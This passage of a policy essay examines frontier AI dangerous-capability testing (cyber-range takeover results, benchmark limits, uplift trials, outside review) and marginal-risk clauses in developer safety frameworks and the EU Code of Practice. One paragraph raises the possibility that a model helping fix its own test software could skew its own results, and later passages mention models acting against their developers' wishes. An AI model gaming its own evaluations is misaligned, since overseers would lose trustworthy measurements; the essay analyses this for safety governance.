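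Such conditions make sense in a rule-out test because a model that fails with its safeguards off and no defenders present will probably fail against a defended network too. But they make a success harder to interpret. The Astra results show that the models can take over this hardened network from a favorable starting position, but not that they could get into it from outside or avoid a capable security team.

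The UK's National Cyber Security Centre interpreted the results similarly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices his agency often sees. But he warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He expected openly downloadable models to match the newest models' ability during 2027. Anyone can run a downloadable model without the developer's safeguards, so testing with safeguards off will become more realistic.

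Zero Energy showed a floor effect with GPT-5.6 Sol and a ceiling effect with the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 74% to 100%, and they set no upper limit on what it can do. A test with several levels of difficulty gives more information. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, the company's set of attacks on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 15% to 30% on medium ones.

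AISI plans to better isolate the next version of Zero Energy's network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to spread once inside. A model that can't break in might still be able to spread, and the two abilities call for different safeguards.

### Whether any benchmark can keep ruling out danger

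A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, predicted that if progress continued at its current pace, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Models were already passing nearly all the existing tests, and harder ones were becoming slower and more expensive to build. Even Zero Energy, a later test, was not hard enough to stop the first new generation of models that AISI tried on it.

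The researcher agrees that builders can still pay for harder tests, and the prediction covers only benchmarks that existed by 2026. But money doesn't remove the delay in building them, so a developer may have to decide on a release before the test is ready.

Others suggest testing models on unsolved research problems or open-ended simulations, such as running a business. Most of these tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities, even if they measure progress well. A model that fails to prove a new theorem could still attack a company network, because the attack doesn't require the theorem. For the same reason, the medium FrontierCyber challenges that GPT-6 Astra still fails can't by themselves show that the model is safe.

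The prediction also applies equally to all dangers, but benchmarks may stop being able to rule out dangerous cyberattack capabilities while they can still rule out some harms that require rarer skills. That difference may not last long, though, because Anthropic's biology decision in February already depended more on trials with people than on benchmark scores.

A good test should stop clearing models once they are dangerous. If an attack needs five abilities and a model has all of them, harder questions on any of the five can't show that the model is safe. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work, which requires a different kind of test. The METR researcher makes a similar point, which seems right. When a developer runs out of tests that can rule out danger, the tests may be too easy or the model may have crossed the threshold, and the developer shouldn't assume that the tests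 are too easy.

### Uplift studies, expert judgment and outside review

An uplift study measures how much a model improves what people can do. It comes closer to the feared harm than a quiz does, because it includes the person who would use the model. In one of Anthropic's trials, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours over three days on a planning task, some with a model and some with only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but experts judged no plan likely to succeed.

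Such trials are slow, expensive and imprecise. Paying twenty people $300 an hour for 20 hours each would cost $120,000, not including the cost of grading their plans. With ten people in each group, a trial would usually detect a difference only if it were very large, at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

Small changes in test conditions can also outweigh the effect of a new model. In a separate virology trial, participants wrote plans that experts checked for 18 possible critical failures. The group using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, the Opus 4.6 group had three days and averaged 6.6, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days and averaged 5.6. The extra time alone could explain this order.

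Anthropic also lowered the warning mark for this trial from an average below 4.5 critical failures to one below 1.8, after further analysis and advice from experts. The company argues that the new mark better reflects the obstacles to turning a plan into physical work. That may be correct, and the Opus 4.6 group's average was above both marks. But the change made the warning harder to trigger after the Opus 4.5 group had come within about one failure of the old mark. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if Anthropic set the mark before each generation of trials.

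Expert judgment is faster and cheaper. More than a dozen specialists probed Opus 4.6 for biological risks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did its own testing in one week. Experts can notice a serious weakness that no automated test covers, such as poor judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. But they may be badly wrong about their own productivity. Based on its controlled trials with software developers, METR doubts that staff can accurately estimate AI's effect on their work. For surveys, it recommends neutral wording, more respondents and the option to give an exact percentage or a chance below 1%.

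When the experts work for the developer, outsiders also have to trust people with an interest in the answer. A similar problem can arise when a developer uses a model to help test itself. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such access to influence its own results. Anthropic found no evidence of such intentions in Opus 4.6.

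Outside review deals with part of this problem. METR saw unpublished evidence and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it found Anthropic's published evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

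That evidence could not have informed the February release, because METR's review ran from March 6 to April 27. Anthropic announced the stronger Mythos Preview during the review, on April 7. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it didn't, and it removed nothing. An outside review would be more useful if the reviewer had access before release and the developer had no general veto over publication. METR wants to limit the developer's control to removing sensitive information. A seven-week review would still delay a release unless it began during training.

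## Safety requirements that depend on what competitors release

When a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to decide how strong its safeguards must be. Several rules let this decision depend on other companies' models. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer adjust its safeguards when other companies' systems already pose comparable risk. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also reduces some duties for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

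### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model needs them during development too. Version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, added a clause that allows OpenAI to change the required safeguards. It works like this:

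1. Another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it.
2. OpenAI judges that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area. A competitor's weak cyber safeguards would not justify weaker ones for biology.
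4. OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's.
5. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment and share information supporting its claim to be more protective.

The clause can change what OpenAI has to do about a dangerous capability, but not what counts as one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release in 2026 can't make OpenAI's model look less capable.

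The clause doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to name the competitor, publish its estimate of the overall risk, or restore its original safeguards if the competitor later improves. Competitors can also affect decisions without the clause, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That provision doesn't require a special announcement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

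Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first written years earlier. The rewrite may change the clause.

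### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists other companies' models among the factors that determine whether the remaining misuse risk from a release is acceptable, rather than covering them in a separate clause. Its rationale is that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk. The corresponding list for the risk that a model itself undermines human control doesn't mention competitors' models, which makes sense because a rival's unsafe model doesn't make Google's own any easier to control.

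Competitors also affect how well Google has to protect a model against theft. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but Google may accept a lower one if it matches what others apply to similar models. This exception appears in both the September 2025 and April 2026 editions. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the April edition raised the recommended levels for weapons, cyber and manipulation capabilities.

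Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, says the company had committed to reducing its own risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Since February, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

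Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that others unavoidably pose. If it makes this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

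| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors' models can affect | Required safeguards in one capability area | Whether misuse risk is acceptable; level of security | Whether to go ahead despite high industry-wide risk |
| Minimum set by the competitor | Must be more protective | Matching similar models can be enough for security; none stated for other safeguards | None stated |
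| Extra publication | Acknowledgement and supporting information | None stated | Comparison with competitors, its role, expected benefits, advocacy |
| Extra approval | None stated | None stated | Board and trust, if the argument is important |

OpenAI's rule has the clearest limit on how far safeguards can fall, while Anthropic's requires the fullest explanation. Anthropic's requirements can also rise. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there are such competitors and all of them have strong safety measures, it promises to match those measures, and to delay development until it can. Both promises apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also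 pause in other circumstances.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, which it calls systemic. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time.

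A model can serve as the reference once it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its developer has found the risk acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. Whoever makes the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to doubt its safety. The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

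1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, behavior or safeguards could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

The main benefit is that the developer doesn't need independent outsiders to evaluate the model for that risk, though it still has to run its own evaluations. If the benchmarks are so hard that both models score zero, the second condition is met even if the new model is considerably more capable.

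A company knows its own earlier models well but rarely knows a competitor's closed model in such detail, so most comparisons will probably be between models from the same company. This limits how much a careless competitor can lower the standard, but it favors established developers, because a newcomer with no assessed model may have to pay for outside evaluation that an older company can avoid.

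The Code also exempts models from its security commitment if they are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it means one company's open release can remove a duty from many others.

The Code also calls for state-of-the-art safety frameworks and evaluations, and defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond established best practice. The AI Act itself requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art. If a researcher finds a much better way next year to reveal dangerous abilities, a developer that keeps using this year's method could fall short of the standard, even though its model hasn't changed.

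This standard changes as the best available methods improve, whereas a marginal-risk clause responds to the weakest safeguards. It leaves developers less certain about what they must do, since somebody has to decide when a new method is good enough to expect. Copying the Code's wording doesn't remove that uncertainty. METR (2025) published a template framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, but said it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

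Even state-of-the-art tests may be too easy to rule out a danger, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. A state-of-the-art standard describes only the quality of the work, so the law also needs a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

### How small increases add up

Suppose the riskiest system on the market has a risk score of 100, and a rule allows each new system to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already released. Five developers each release one system and use the full allowance. The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

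| Release | Up to 10% above the riskiest system so far | Up to 10% above the original system | Fixed limit of 120, with steps of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First developer | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Second developer | 121 | 110 | 120 |
| Third developer | 133 | 110 | 120 |
| Fourth developer | 146 | 110 | 120 |
| Fifth developer | 161 | 110 | 120 |

Under the first rule, the highest risk rises by 61%, because 1.1 to the fifth power is 1.61. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 10%. If all five release another system, the total increase reaches 159%.

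Comparing every system with either the original one or a fixed limit stops the drift. The original system is easier to agree on, because nobody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. But if it was already too dangerous, every later system may be too. A fixed limit avoids that problem only if somebody can justify the number.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already define dangerous capabilities against fixed baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. These baselines prevent a capability from seeming harmless just because competitors offer it too. They don't fix how much risk may remain after safeguards, and that amount can depend on competitors' models.

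OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards be more protective than the competitor's prevents drift if the two models are equally capable, but it may not if OpenAI's model is stronger. Suppose a competitor's safeguards let through 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's let through 9%, but each answer from OpenAI's model is 30% more useful to an attacker. With the same number of requests, OpenAI's model would pose 17% more risk despite its better safeguards. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should rule this out, but the framework doesn't define how large a meaningful increase is.

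The EU Code allows less drift, because a new model can't score noticeably higher than its reference. Tiny differences could still accumulate if developers always used the latest model as the reference. An unnoticed increase of 1% in each of 20 comparisons would raise the risk by 22%. Developers would prevent this if they compared every new model with the same fully assessed one.

### The case for considering competitors

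OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all argue that one company's safeguards have limited effect when others don't have them. Google DeepMind says that some protections would benefit society only if all relevant organizations provided a similar level of protection. It recommends very strong security for a model that can fully automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it.

The argument is strongest when an equally capable model is freely available. If a model's safeguards stop 95 of 100 misuse attempts, but the people behind 80% of those blocked attempts succeed with an unprotected model instead, the safeguards prevent only 19 successful attempts. They still help, because some people won't find the unprotected model or be able to run it. If the developer relaxed the safeguards so that they stopped only 50 attempts, they would prevent 10 successful ones, and 9 more would succeed.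 Whoever writes a marginal-risk clause has to specify whether that difference matters.

Safeguards also burden developers, and a rule that applies to only one developer puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In July 2026, it said that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

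OpenAI has since said in *People must remain in control of the future* that its pause in September 2026 hurt it competitively, and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It paused anyway, so competition doesn't make caution impossible. The company also proposes shared standards, which would remove the disadvantage without weakening anyone's safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

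### The case against

The main objection is that the least careful developer sets the standard. If a competitor's safeguards stop only 40% of misuse attempts, a company that has promised to stop 95% could lower its own to just above 40% and still be more protective than the competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both recognize this danger, which they call a "race to the bottom". To guard against it, OpenAI relies on its other conditions, especially the limit on overall risk, while Anthropic relies on disclosure and approval by its board and trust.

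Disclosure lets outsiders object, but it doesn't prevent a bad decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls Anthropic's new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is a fair description of much of it, since Anthropic says the goals in its safety roadmap are not hard commitments. The policy does set a minimum that doesn't depend on competitors, which is that Anthropic will maintain or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic revised it four times between April and July 2026, so the company could also weaken or drop this minimum.

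Comparisons between developers can also be unfair. The first company to reach a dangerous capability has no similar model to point to, so it must put full safeguards in place. A later one may be able to do less because another company has already created the risk. The comparison is also harder when a competitor publishes little about its safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the competitor's safeguards are weaker before it can use its clause, but Google's framework doesn't state how certain Google must be.

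The other objection is that risks from several systems add up. Suppose the original system in the table has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and the later systems have proportionally higher chances, up to 1.61%. If the chances are independent, there is about a 7.5% chance that at least one of the six systems contributes to a catastrophe in a given year. Describing each addition as small compared with what already exists obscures most of that total.

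Defenders of marginal-risk clauses can reply that the chances often aren't independent. An attacker who already has one suitable model may gain nothing from a second, so adding the percentages counts the same attack several times. This reply is good for misuse of nearly identical models but much weaker for accidents and for models that act against their developers' wishes, because each company's system can fail separately.

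A fixed limit for each system doesn't solve this problem by itself. Six systems with a 1% chance each would have a combined chance of 5.9%. To keep the total below 5%, each would have to stay below about 0.85%, and that limit would have to fall again if a seventh developer arrived. No company can enforce such a limit on its competitors. Anthropic's policy says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.
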